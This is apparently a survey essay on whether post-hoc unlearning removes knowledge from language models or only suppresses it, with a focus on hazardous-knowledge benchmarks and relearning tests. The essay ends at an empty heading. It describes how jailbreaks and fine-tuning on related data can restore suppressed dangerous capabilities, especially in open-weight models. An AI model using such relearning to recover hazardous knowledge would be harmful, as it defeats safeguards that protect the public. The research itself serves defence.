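# Can post-hoc unlearning remove knowledge from a language model, or only suppress it?

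## What unlearning does, and how suppression differs from removal

Machine unlearning is a set of techniques for making a trained model lose something it learned in training, such as one person's data, the text of a novel or knowledge that would help someone attack a computer network. Post-hoc unlearning does this by changing the finished model instead of training a replacement from scratch. Research on unlearning in large language models has grown quickly, and *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 180 papers published since 2021. Over the same years, researchers repeatedly found that models that seem to have lost the knowledge often regain it after a little further training.

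### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. It calculates these probabilities using its weights, which are adjustable numbers that start out random. Most models have billions of them. In pretraining, the developer runs a huge body of text through the model and computes a loss, which is a penalty for giving low probability to the token that actually came next. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is about 0.1 for a token given a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for one given 0.01. Gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Over billions or trillions of tokens, these small shifts produce the model's grammar, facts and skills.

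Fine-tuning is the same procedure, but it starts from the finished weights and uses far less text, sometimes with a different loss. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. It can't look up and delete a record, because the weights contain no records. The first warning to policymakers in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) is that nobody can cleanly find and delete the part of a model that holds a given document, as one would in a database. Fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for everything else it does.

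### What developers want to delete

The demand for deletion came first from privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers have often taken this to cover models trained on the data, although Bogen and colleagues note that this reading is still open to debate. Copyright holders have a similar complaint about books and articles in the training data. Safety became a motive later. A model pretrained on the open web may pick up knowledge useful for making a weapon. Training it to refuse dangerous questions leaves that knowledge in the model, where a jailbreak (a prompt worded to get around the refusal) could extract it. Removing the knowledge would prevent this.

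The reference model is the trained model that still has the unwanted knowledge. The forget set contains examples of what it should lose, and the retain set contains examples of what it must keep. The oracle model, the ideal for comparison, is trained from scratch on the same data without the unwanted material. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, built both models at small scale. Their reference model had 100 million weights and trained on two billion tokens, half English and half Korean. The oracle had the same design but trained only on the English half. An oracle is usually unavailable for a commercial model because retraining costs too much and outside auditors cannot access the training data.

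Even an oracle is an imperfect ideal. Bogen and colleagues point out that models generalise beyond their training documents, so an image model trained without a single copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still produce something very like him. Similarly, removing every paper on a toxic molecule from the corpus does not guarantee that a model cannot work out the synthesis from general chemistry.

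This is where privacy and safety part ways. The privacy goal concerns particular records. The forget set and the retain set together make up the whole training corpus, and the unlearned model should match one trained on the retain set alone. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey, write this as

$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*)$$

where $p^*$ is the output distribution of the retrained model, $\mathcal{P}$ the set of distributions that the unlearning method can reach, and $D$ some measure of distance. The safety goal concerns a capability. Nobody has a list of all the documents that contributed to it, so both sets are samples, and neither need come from the training corpus at all. The method has to spread the effect from the sample to everything of the same kind.

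Choosing the forget set, the sample of text to be unlearned, is hard even when the request names a specific song or book, because quotations and near-duplicates are scattered through trillions of tokens. Jha, Allouah and Khatua (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, found that unlearning with forget sets assembled by the obvious text searches often suppressed the requested content only weakly. Forget sets chosen using information about the evaluation led to almost complete suppression of the requested passages, but also damaged the model's retention of other content.

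### Three standard objectives

Most methods fine-tune the reference model on a loss with two parts, one that spoils performance on the forget set and one that protects it on the retain set. Write $\theta$ for the weights. Gradient difference minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where both terms are ordinary cross-entropy and $\alpha$ is a number the developer sets. It runs training backwards on the forget set and forwards on the retain set. With $\alpha = 0$ only the backward part remains, a method called gradient ascent. Cross-entropy has no ceiling (as the probability of a token falls towards zero, its loss grows without limit), so the optimiser can always gain by making the forget outputs still worse, and it may wreck the rest of the model on the way. That is why the retain term matters so much, and why Ren and colleagues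 list a whole family of variants designed to slow the collapse.

Maximum entropy minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = L_{\text{uniform}}(\theta) + L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{uniform}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions, taken here between the model's output on forget text and an even spread over the vocabulary. It trains the model to guess blindly wherever the forget material comes up. This forget term does have a floor: once the output is uniform, there is nothing more to gain.

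RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, acts inside the network. A model processes text in successive layers, and each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, its activations. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, pick one layer $\ell$ and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}} \lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}} \lVert h_\theta(t) - h_{\text{ref}}(t) \rVert^2$$

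Here $h_\theta(t)$ is the activation of token $t$ at that layer in the model being changed, $h_{\text{ref}}(t)$ is the same activation in the unchanged reference model, $u$ is a random direction fixed at the start, and $c$ is a scaling factor. The loss pushes activations on forget text towards a meaningless point, so later layers receive input they cannot use. On retain text, it keeps activations close to their original values. The method changes only three layers, $\ell$ and the two before it.

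In their survey, Ren and colleagues class gradient ascent and related methods as meant to remove knowledge, and RMU as meant to suppress it. But they report growing evidence that, in practice, gradient ascent often suppresses knowledge too.

### What WMDP measures

Li and colleagues developed RMU alongside a test for it, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which has 3,668 four-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber security. Publishing hazardous knowledge would be dangerous, so the questions cover knowledge that comes before it, is closely related to it or forms part of it. To check whether these questions were a good proxy, the researchers kept back 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. The model Zephyr-7B scored about as well on those as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning.

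Random guessing scores 25% on WMDP. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cyber questions. The model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but its accuracy dropped sharply on the virology and computer-security sections, the subjects closest to the forget set.

WMDP tests knowledge, so a high score does not necessarily mean a model is dangerous, since the model may lack the reasoning needed to use what it knows. Li and colleagues treat a low score as a sign that the knowledge is probably missing. That inference seems fair for a model fresh from pretraining, but it is much weaker after unlearning, because the method directly changes the behaviour that the test measures. Li and colleagues recognised this problem, writing that because RMU alters so few layers, it "perhaps obfuscates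 knowledge more than unlearns it".

A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read the right answer off the unlearned model's activations, did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for jailbreak prompts broke the original Yi-34B model in under 50 steps but got gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500, though it was tried on only one prompt from each of the two fields. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a reason to discount the probe result. Probes read activations, and information can be in the weights without showing up in the activations. Hand-written jailbreaks have drawn answers from RMU models on which probes found little.

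### The relearning test

A more thorough check is a relearning test, which fine-tunes the unlearned model on data related to the forget set and measures how fast the lost performance returns. Lee and colleagues run theirs at several learning rates (which scale each update to the weights) and record the best recovery, so that unlearning doesn't look robust just because an attacker chose a poor learning rate.

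Suppose a reference model scores 70% on a four-choice exam, and two developers apply different unlearning methods to it. The resulting models, A and B, both score 25%, which is chance, and no exam question distinguishes them. An oracle model that never saw the material also scores 25%. All three models then go through the same fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning steps | Model A | Model B | Oracle model |
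|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 20 | 61% | 27% | 27% |
| 100 | 69% | 36% | 37% |
| 500 | 70% | 54% | 55% |

Model A is a case of suppression: it no longer shows the knowledge, but its weights still let it recover the knowledge quickly. Model B is a case of removal, because it recovers the knowledge no faster than the oracle, which never had it. Any model will improve if someone teaches it the subject, so the test is whether it improves faster than the oracle. Real results can fall anywhere between the two columns. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) uses the term "representation-level attenuation" for an intermediate case, where the method weakens the knowledge inside the model without eliminating it.

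The table would be hard to interpret without its last column, because the number of steps a model takes to relearn information does not by itself show whether the information was hidden or gone. Deeb and Roger object to bare relearning times for this reason. Some methods also aim to slow fine-tuning in general, which can look like removal. Deeb and Roger instead unlearned a set of mutually independent facts, mainly in Llama 3 8B, then fine-tuned the model on 628 of them and tested it on 157 others. Learning the year of one event does not teach the year of another, so any recovery on the held-out facts must come from what the weights already contained. Gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers all failed this test. Where unlearning had reduced accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%, fine-tuning recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on the unlearned facts. The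 methods and the model date from 2024, so the figure is best read as the starting point for later work.

Deeb and Roger also offer a stricter definition for a single fact. For example, suppose a model has learned whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has fully removed the answer only if the final weights would be the same, apart from the randomness of training, had the true answer been the other year. In symbols, $I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$, meaning that the unlearned weights $U(\theta)$ share no information with the answer $Y$.

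Whether suppressed knowledge returns also depends on the data used in the test. In a controlled experiment on a memorised secret, *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) found that after one kind of edit, a single training step on the secret brought it back, while the unedited model needed two. Fifty steps on background text that never mentioned the secret did not revive it. Suppression can therefore survive ordinary further training but fail immediately when someone trains the model on the right material. Matching outputs does not protect against relearning either. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a reference model to imitate an oracle, and it still relearned faster than the oracle did.

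### Who holds the weights

How much the difference between suppression and removal matters in practice depends on how the developer releases the model. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and lets customers send prompts, and sometimes fine-tune, through an interface. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and train them further, and the developer cannot recall them. Li and colleagues designed RMU mainly for closed models. A provider can apply unlearning just before serving the model and keep an unrestricted version for approved users such as virologists. They said their work did not address relearning in open models.

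Tamper resistance matters most when attackers can download a model's weights. It is the amount of fine-tuning or other modification a model withstands before the unwanted capability returns. Ren and colleagues suggest that data-protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal, while filtering harmful knowledge may need only suppression. That is plausible for closed models but looks too lenient for open ones, since someone determined to get the harmful knowledge can run the relearning test as an attack.

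### The dispute

One side, put most bluntly in Lee's essay *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, holds that pretraining spreads a capability through weights that support many other behaviours, so fine-tuning with little compute can only disconnect the capability, and removing it will always take a lot of compute. The other side blames the objectives and expects that fine-tuning with better ones can slow relearning to the oracle's pace. If the first side is right, a developer who wants to publish weights without some piece of knowledge must either filter the material out of the pretraining data or use distillation, which trains a student model, with new or heavily damaged weights, to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs.

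## The view that fine-tuning cannot erase what pretraining spread through the weights

Bruce Lee, first author of the paper that introduced the English-and-Korean models, makes the fullest case for this view in his essay *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*. He wrote it shortly before his team presented that paper at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. He calls the essay a personal account and says it leans on intuition, but it proposes a mechanism for the fast relearning that other researchers had measured.

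### Lee's argument

Lee argues that "neural networks don't organize themselves by capability". Training keeps whatever weights help to predict the next token, and the same weights end up serving many behaviours. A model that reads both English and Korean news might use many of the same weights to keep track of names, dates and the order of events in either language, and its ability to read Korean is a consequence of that shared structure. Lee thinks unlearning researchers assume more separation than this without noticing it. Nobody believes that a network keeps each capability in its own compartment, but the search for low-compute methods makes sense only if one can more or less reverse what gradient descent built, and if a capability is separate enough to target without using about as much compute as retraining.

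He borrows a term from statistics to describe this. A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps everything the data can tell you about some quantity. If you want to know how biased a coin is, the number of heads in a hundred tosses is sufficient, and the order in which they fell adds nothing. Lee thinks loosely of the weights as a summary of this sort, covering everything in the corpus that helps prediction. The count of heads has no separate entry for the thirty-seventh toss, and the weights have none for Korean. (With a coin, you could still subtract a toss if you knew how it landed. Gradient ascent amounts to a hope that weights work the same way.)

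The argument needs two more premises. The first is that unlearning usually moves the weights very little, so the structure behind the capability survives and only the route from that structure to the output changes. The second is that later fine-tuning on related data can reconnect the surviving structure, which takes a much smaller change than building the capability from scratch. The capability therefore returns quickly, because the weights are "already primed for it". We can call the three premises sharing, small change and reconnection.

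Lee concludes that real removal would mean rebuilding the shared structure, which takes more compute the more of it has to change. He says existing methods don't work and suspects that no method will. He thinks the goal of finding a robust algorithm that needs little compute "may be incoherent, given how neural networks learn". This follows if one grants his premises, because such an algorithm has to leave most of the structure unchanged, and if the capability consists in that structure, it remains too.

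He makes some exceptions. Robust unlearning that takes little compute might become possible if frontier-sized models were ever sparse and fully interpretable, since someone could then find the relevant weights. A developer who only needs suppression can already get it with little compute. He also thinks that enough damage to the weights makes removal possible, though it doesn't guarantee it.

### Copying the oracle

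Lee and colleagues tested what happens when fine-tuning makes a model's outputs match the oracle's almost perfectly. They had trained the oracle themselves, so they could use it as a teacher.

The experiment had two settings. The language setting used the 100-million-weight reference model and its English-only oracle. The arithmetic setting used larger models, with 300 million weights, and a million generated problems, some written as bare equations and some as short word problems about marbles or cookies. The goal was to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The reference model trained for 1,000 steps on all four operations mixed with English text. The oracle trained for the same number of steps, with extra English text in place of the multiplication and division problems.

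The team then fine-tuned the reference model to copy the oracle's predictions. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next token,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y p_{\text{oracle}}(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{p_{\text{oracle}}(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the text so far and $y$ runs over every token that could come next. The loss is zero only when the two models give the same probability to every token. The copying used the pretraining text, Korean included, so the reference model learned to be as bad at Korean as a model that had never read any. This was not a light touch. In the language setting the training went through the whole mixed corpus once, at the same learning rate as pretraining, so it cost about as much as making the model in the first place.

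As a control, the team trained a network with random starting weights using the same teacher, text and loss. The divergence fell towards zero for both students.

The team then ran the relearning test on three models: the copy that started as the reference model, the copy that started from random weights, and the oracle. They fine-tuned each on the forget material for 500 steps, or about eight million tokens in the language setting and two million in the arithmetic one. They repeated every run at ten learning rates spanning a factor of a thousand and checked performance every five steps.

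In both settings, the copy that had started as the reference model picked up the lost skills much faster than the other two. The copy that had started from random weights relearned at about the oracle's pace. The gap appeared at every learning rate, not only the best one for the attacker. Lee and colleagues present these results as curves and don't summarize the gap in a single number.

The result is hard to explain by anything other than the starting weights, because these were the only difference between the two copies, which went through the same training and ended with nearly the same outputs. Lee and colleagues write in the abstract of the published version that training can change a model's behaviour drastically while leaving its underlying capabilities intact.

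This counts against methods whose loss depends on a model only through its outputs, as it does in gradient difference, maximum entropy and oracle copying. We can write such a loss as $\mathcal{L}(\theta) = F(f_\theta)$, where $f_\theta$ is the function that turns text into predictions and $F$ is the score the developer chose. Two models that compute the same function get the same score. The two copies computed nearly the same function, yet one relearned far faster than the other. No choice of $F$ can give one a good score and the other a bad score, so a developer who minimizes such a loss still can't tell which kind of model it has produced.

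The copies matched closely but not exactly, and the match covers text like the pretraining corpus, so they might differ on inputs unlike that text. The forgotten skills were also very large. Korean made up half of the reference model's corpus, whereas hazardous material is a tiny fraction of a real corpus, so the experiment can't show whether a narrow set of facts would leave as much behind.

### Looking for the knowledge in the weights

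Nobody can look at a large model's weights and see whether its knowledge of Korean is still there. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses networks small enough to inspect this way. These two-layer networks take a list of true-or-false inputs and learn to detect whether the inputs satisfy a logical formula such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true, or inputs 0, 3, 7 and 9 are all true", and so on. Each group of inputs is a clause, which stands in for a concept. After training, a reader can find the clauses in the first layer, where certain neurons have clearly positive weights on exactly the inputs that belong to one clause.

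The team then unlearned a clause until the network stopped detecting it altogether but could still detect the others. They compared the weights for that clause before and after using cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 1 when they are unrelated. After gradient ascent, the distance was 0.000 for the neurons that detect clauses and 0.002 for the neurons that suppress false alarms. The pattern that encoded the clause was still there, even though the network no longer responded to it. Cosine distance ignores length, so these figures would not show whether the weights had shrunk uniformly. They are more direct evidence that the structure stayed intact than that the weights barely moved.

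After gradient ascent, training on examples of the lost clause restored 80% detection in a median of seven passes through the data. Training only on the other clauses also restored it in 46% of runs within 60 passes, even though they shared no inputs with the lost clause. That figure was 83% when the clause had instead been unlearned by subtracting the weight change that extra training on it would have produced.

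Kodama and colleagues considered two explanations for the recovery. Further training might move the weights at random, which could be enough to undo a shallow edit, or it might push them back the way they came. They measured how much of the movement during recovery lay along the line of the original erasure. The average fraction was between 0.91 and 1.00, depending on the setting. For a clause of four inputs, movement in a random direction would give about 0.42, so random drift is a poor explanation. The fraction doesn't show which way the weights moved along that line, but since the lost behaviour came back, they probably moved back towards their original values. This is an example of the reconnection premise in a network whose weights one can read. Kodama and colleagues leave the question of whether the same happens in a model with billions of weights to later work.

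The evidence from language models is less direct but is consistent with this. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) concluded from activation-patching and parameter-restoration experiments that fine-tuning methods change how a model retrieves knowledge without erasing it.

What counts as related data is less obvious than Lee's account suggests. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning text brought back forgotten material when it used the same format, even though it was about entirely different people or things. Text about the same people or things in a different format did not bring the material back. This contradicts an earlier benchmark, which found that closeness of topic mattered most. It fits the view that the knowledge is intact but the route to it is blocked, since practice at producing the right form of answer could be enough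 to reopen the route. But unrelated data doesn't always work, as the secret in the controlled memorisation experiment stayed hidden after fifty steps of training on background text.

### Old knowledge and new knowledge

If sharing is what makes knowledge hard to remove, then knowledge that arrived late, and shares little with the rest, should come out more easily. Deeb and Roger ran an early test of this in 2024. Their test on held-out facts gives a recovery rate:

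$$R = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

Even after complete removal, a model would guess a quarter of four-choice questions correctly, so $R$ would not fall to zero.

The recovery rate of at least 88% came from the three of Deeb and Roger's four datasets that covered knowledge from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, a general exam, and a version of WMDP without near-duplicate questions. Retraining still recovered much of the model's knowledge of the dates when they progressively weakened the retain term, which protects other knowledge and so might limit how much a method can remove. This was true even when RMU had pushed accuracy on retained material down to 25%.

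They also checked that their test could detect well-hidden facts. They taught a model some invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% of them right, and then unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. The facts must still have been in the model, because unlearning had not changed the layers that stored them. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on the others stayed at 82%. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%. The experiment deliberately recreates the arrangement Lee describes, in which one part of the model stores the facts and another blocks them.

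The fourth dataset gave a different result. It also paired random names with random birth years, which the model learned by fine-tuning after pretraining, this time with no layers frozen. RMU again left most of the facts recoverable, but after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so very little was left to recover. Deeb and Roger had first reported the opposite, but the result changed after a conference reviewer asked about duplicates and they corrected their original list, which contained some names twice with different birthdays.

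Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, as Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) had observed on tasks defined by explicit rules. That would support Lee's premise about sharing, because only pretraining would store a fact in the structure that everything else uses. But the birthdays were both learned late and random, with no connection to anything else in the model, and either property might make a fact easy to remove. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that they had only one dataset of this kind.

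Later work on models that handle images as well as text found the same contrast. In *PULSE* (2025), unlearning knowledge from fine-tuning reduced a model's general ability by at most about 10%, while unlearning knowledge from pretraining reduced it by more than 90%. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) paired real faces with invented people and real landmarks with fictitious ones. Performance on the invented items, which the model had learned by fine-tuning, collapsed much faster under unlearning. These comparisons show how hard the knowledge is to suppress and how much suppressing it damages the model, but not whether the knowledge stays gone. Still, they mean that success on invented facts may be very little evidence that a method can remove the knowledge safety researchers want to remove.

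None of these studies varied sharing itself, but Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) did in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six models of 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to forget. In a proportion of training steps that ranged from none in one model to all in another, they used a technique that sends whatever the model learns from biology articles into a small reserved set of weights. As a result, the models differed in how much their internal representations of biology overlapped with those of other subjects. The data and the three unlearning methods were the same for all six models.

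At the same degree of forgetting, the models with the least overlap lost about a quarter as much performance on retained text as the model with the most, both under RMU and under a version of gradient ascent. Under a method that pushes the weights away from their starting values, the advantage was only about 1.3-fold, and the error ranges overlapped. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training technique may have changed more than the overlap. Still, this is the best evidence that overlap itself makes unlearning harder.

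The experiment measured damage to other knowledge but not relearning, so it tests only part of Lee's argument. It also shows that a developer can change the degree of sharing during training. Lee would agree, since he recommends such methods himself. His charge of incoherence concerns networks trained in the usual way.

Taken with reconnection, sharing also predicts that unlearning methods will either leave the structure in place or wreck much else along with it. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports this pattern in tests of six unlearning methods on three models. Either the knowledge came back when the prompt emphasised the right keywords, or the unlearning caused catastrophic forgetting, meaning that the model lost much more than it was supposed to.

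### Three claims of different strength

Statements of this view tend to slide between three claims that need different support.

| Claim | What it rules out | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| No output-based loss removes knowledge | Fine-tuning the reference model on any loss computed from its outputs, at any cost | Reconnection, even after the outputs match an oracle's |
| No cheap method removes knowledge | Any method that costs far less than retraining, whatever its loss | Sharing and reconnection, plus a high minimum cost for changing the shared structure |
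| No post-hoc method removes knowledge | Every change to a trained model, at any cost | All of the above, with no budget large enough to overcome it |

The claim about output-based losses has the best support, and it doesn't depend on fine-tuning changing the weights only slightly. The oracle-copying experiment ran for a full pass over the pretraining corpus, so too little training can't explain the outcome. But the loss failed only in combination with weights inherited from the reference model. The copy that started from random weights trained on exactly the same loss and relearned slowly.

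A loss that cannot *guarantee* removal may still sometimes *produce* it. Many settings of the weights give the same outputs, and the loss does not determine which of them training reaches. That depends on the starting point and on the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) keeps familiar losses but changes the rule, so that an update treats each matrix of weights as a unit instead of adjusting every entry separately. With the new rule, a model trained with negative preference optimisation, an output-based relative of gradient ascent, stayed close to the oracle throughout a relearning test. The test was small. It fine-tuned the model on a tenth of the forget set, or 1% of the full dataset, and measured how short a prompt would make the model regenerate an answer, which is much less than regaining a language. Even so, the result counts against the claim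 that no output-based loss can ever work.

The claim about every post-hoc method has the least content, though it sounds the boldest. With an unlimited budget, a developer could replace all the weights with random numbers and train again on filtered text. That would certainly remove the knowledge, and whether it counts as unlearning or retraining is a matter of definition. Lee does not really hold the claim in this form. He writes that robust post-hoc unlearning may not be possible, "at least not efficiently", and his team made relearning slow by distilling an unlearned model into fresh weights. With a limited budget, the claim becomes the one about methods that use little compute.

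The dispute is therefore mostly about how much compute unlearning takes, and there is less evidence on that. The oracle-copying experiment doesn't help, because it used a lot of compute. Wybitul and colleagues make it plausible that sharing increases the compute needed, but they don't show that the amount is always large. Lee says that it is proportional to the amount of structure that has to change, but his argument gives no way to estimate that amount for a particular piece of knowledge. It may be a large part of the network for Korean, and it could be very little for the date of one event.

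A formal proof would settle the matter, and the closest one concerns a different target. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, asked whether unlearning that uses only gradients from the forget set can make a model match one retrained without that set. They proved a negative result for a simple case, a linear model with more weights than it needs. Take two such models that learned from the same two datasets in opposite orders, so that their weights differ by $\Delta_0$. Apply $t$ steps of gradient ascent to both, with step size $\eta$, on a forget set of $k$ examples whose inputs form the matrix $X$. The two updates contain the same correct answers, which cancel when we subtract one from the other, and this leaves

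$$\Delta_t = \left(I + \tfrac{2\eta}{k} X^\top X\right)^t \Delta_0$$

Each step enlarges the part of the difference between the two models that lies along the forget data and leaves the rest unchanged. Their predictions therefore diverge exponentially, and after enough steps at most one of the models can be close to the retrained model.

Yu and colleagues saw the same kind of divergence in Llama and Qwen language models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on the same four datasets in four different orders, then had it unlearn one of the datasets. The damage to the models' accuracy on school mathematics problems varied by more than 20% with the order. Unlearning was also slowest right after the model had learned the forget set, which counts against any simple rule that knowledge learned late is easy to remove.

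The theorem doesn't prove Lee's point, however. It doesn't cover methods that use a retain set, which include most methods developers would consider. It also addresses whether a model matches the retrained one, not how quickly it relearns. A model could differ from the retrained one in many of its predictions and still be just as slow to regain the lost knowledge.

The remaining evidence for this view is the record of failed attempts, which is still changing. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applied Deeb and Roger's test to a newer method that acts on internal representations. Among models with nearly identical accuracy on the forget set before the test, adding the new technique led to consistently lower accuracy on the held-out facts afterwards. Less recovery isn't the same as removal, but Lee's argument gives no reason to expect steady progress from simple changes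 to the objective.

Lee acknowledges the weakest point of his argument in a footnote to the reconnection premise. He writes that the premise has consistent empirical support, citing work that found unlearned models sit in "sharp regions" of the loss landscape, where a small change to the weights can restore the capability. But he adds that he lacks "a formal argument for why it must be true a priori". Without one, the sharpness could be a property of neural networks or a result of the objectives people have tried so far, and a better objective could change it only in the second case.

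## The view that better objectives could remove it, and what each view predicts

The weights that Lee thinks unlearning can't reach exist, because the oracle model has them and still handles the retained text well. Sharing weights between behaviours therefore doesn't by itself rule out removal. Post-hoc unlearning starts from the reference model and searches for weights like the oracle's, with the objective defining success. On this view, the searches have failed because their objectives gave the best possible score to weights that only hide the knowledge.

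Lee can accept all of this, since his claim is about how much compute removal takes. His opponents have to explain what was wrong with the objectives that failed, and then show that a better one works with much less compute than training a new model.

### What was wrong with the failed methods

Some of the clearest evidence comes from image classifiers, which are small enough for researchers to train an oracle from scratch without the data to be forgotten. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, then had it unlearn 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. The pictures had to be unusual because an oracle recognises a typical aeroplane whether or not it has seen that photograph. The oracle got just under half of the 500 right, and several unlearning methods brought the trained classifier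 down to about the same level. The models were then fine-tuned on the retained photographs alone. The oracle's accuracy on the 500 pictures barely changed, while that of some unlearned models rose to nearly 100%.

Stopping too early can't explain this, because the unlearning ran for 100 passes through the data, against 300 for the original training. Siddiqui and colleagues attribute the failure to what the objectives measured. The methods that failed worst scored a model by its outputs or activations and put no constraint on its weights, which ended up close to where they had started. The oracle's weights were in a different region. Blends of the original classifier's weights and the oracle's performed badly, whereas blends of the original and a typical failed model performed well at every proportion. Models unlearned with the team's own objectives, which push the weights away from their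 starting point, resisted relearning much better, although the most resistant also had the lowest accuracy on new photographs.

In language models, unlearning may also fail because a method changes too little of the network. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, note that RMU updates only three layers, while an attacker can fine-tune every layer. Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, call such altered layers "cover layers" because they mask knowledge that remains in the others. To get around them, their method puts blocks of the unlearned model back into the original and unlearns them again. In Deeb and Roger's test on held-out facts, Llama 3 8B scored 38.8% on a version of WMDP after this method, compared with 52% to 67% after five earlier methods.

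Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, answer Lee most directly. They accept that harmful and harmless abilities share representations and think this is why unlearning fails, but they conclude that the objective should avoid the shared part. An update that makes "Paris" less likely as the capital of France may work by damaging the model's grasp of capitals in general. In one test, unlearning that fact also weakened the model's recall of Madrid as the capital of Spain, 84% as much. An attacker can then bring the fact back by training the model on related text, which repairs its general grasp of capitals.

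Sondej and Yang checked this on 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. Unlearning that happened before the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1% survived the attack, but the attack could usually reverse unlearning that happened later. Deeb and Roger had allowed up to 5% damage, which might explain why so much knowledge came back in their tests. But Sondej and Yang found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, as the highest one at which the pattern held, so it needs testing on other models.

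Siddiqui and colleagues therefore recommend moving the weights a long way, while Sondej and Yang recommend disturbing as little as possible. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, tested which idea better predicts resistance to recovery, using 30 unlearned Llama models with 1 or 3 billion weights. The distance the weights had moved had a rank correlation of only −0.36 with the amount of knowledge recovered, where −1 would be a perfect ordering. A score for whether the changes fell on weights that matter more for forget text than for retain text had a correlation of −0.78. They reason that fine-tuning can only move a weight that the training text activates, so a change to weights that only the forbidden subject activates should survive training on anything else. They acknowledge that this argument is weaker if the attacker has text on that subject.

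The right objective may also depend on what the developer wants to remove. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, argue that models represent factual knowledge and toxic language differently, so removing them requires different losses. The loss they used for dangerous knowledge cut toxicity by only 2–3%, compared with 6–24% for a loss that targets toxicity at several layers. Their loss for dangerous knowledge did badly on one of the four models they tried, Llama 3.1 8B, where it scored 0.00 on a measure that combines forgetting with retained ability. The untouched model scored 0.29. They ran no relearning tests, so their results are evidence about how well these losses suppress knowledge or behavior, but not about whether they remove it.

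### Building slow recovery into the objective

The oracle-copying experiment counted against losses that depend on a model only through its outputs, but a developer doesn't have to use such a loss. Fan and colleagues treat relearning as an opponent's move and include it in the objective:

$$\min_\theta \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \rho} G(\theta + \delta) + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) \Big]$$

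Here $G$ is a penalty that is high while the model still shows the knowledge, $\delta$ is any change to the weights of size at most $\rho$, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the retain term. A model scores well only if the knowledge stays hidden after the worst small change to its weights. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) aims to lengthen the relearning delay directly, partly by repeatedly mixing the weights with new random values.

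### An example with two weights

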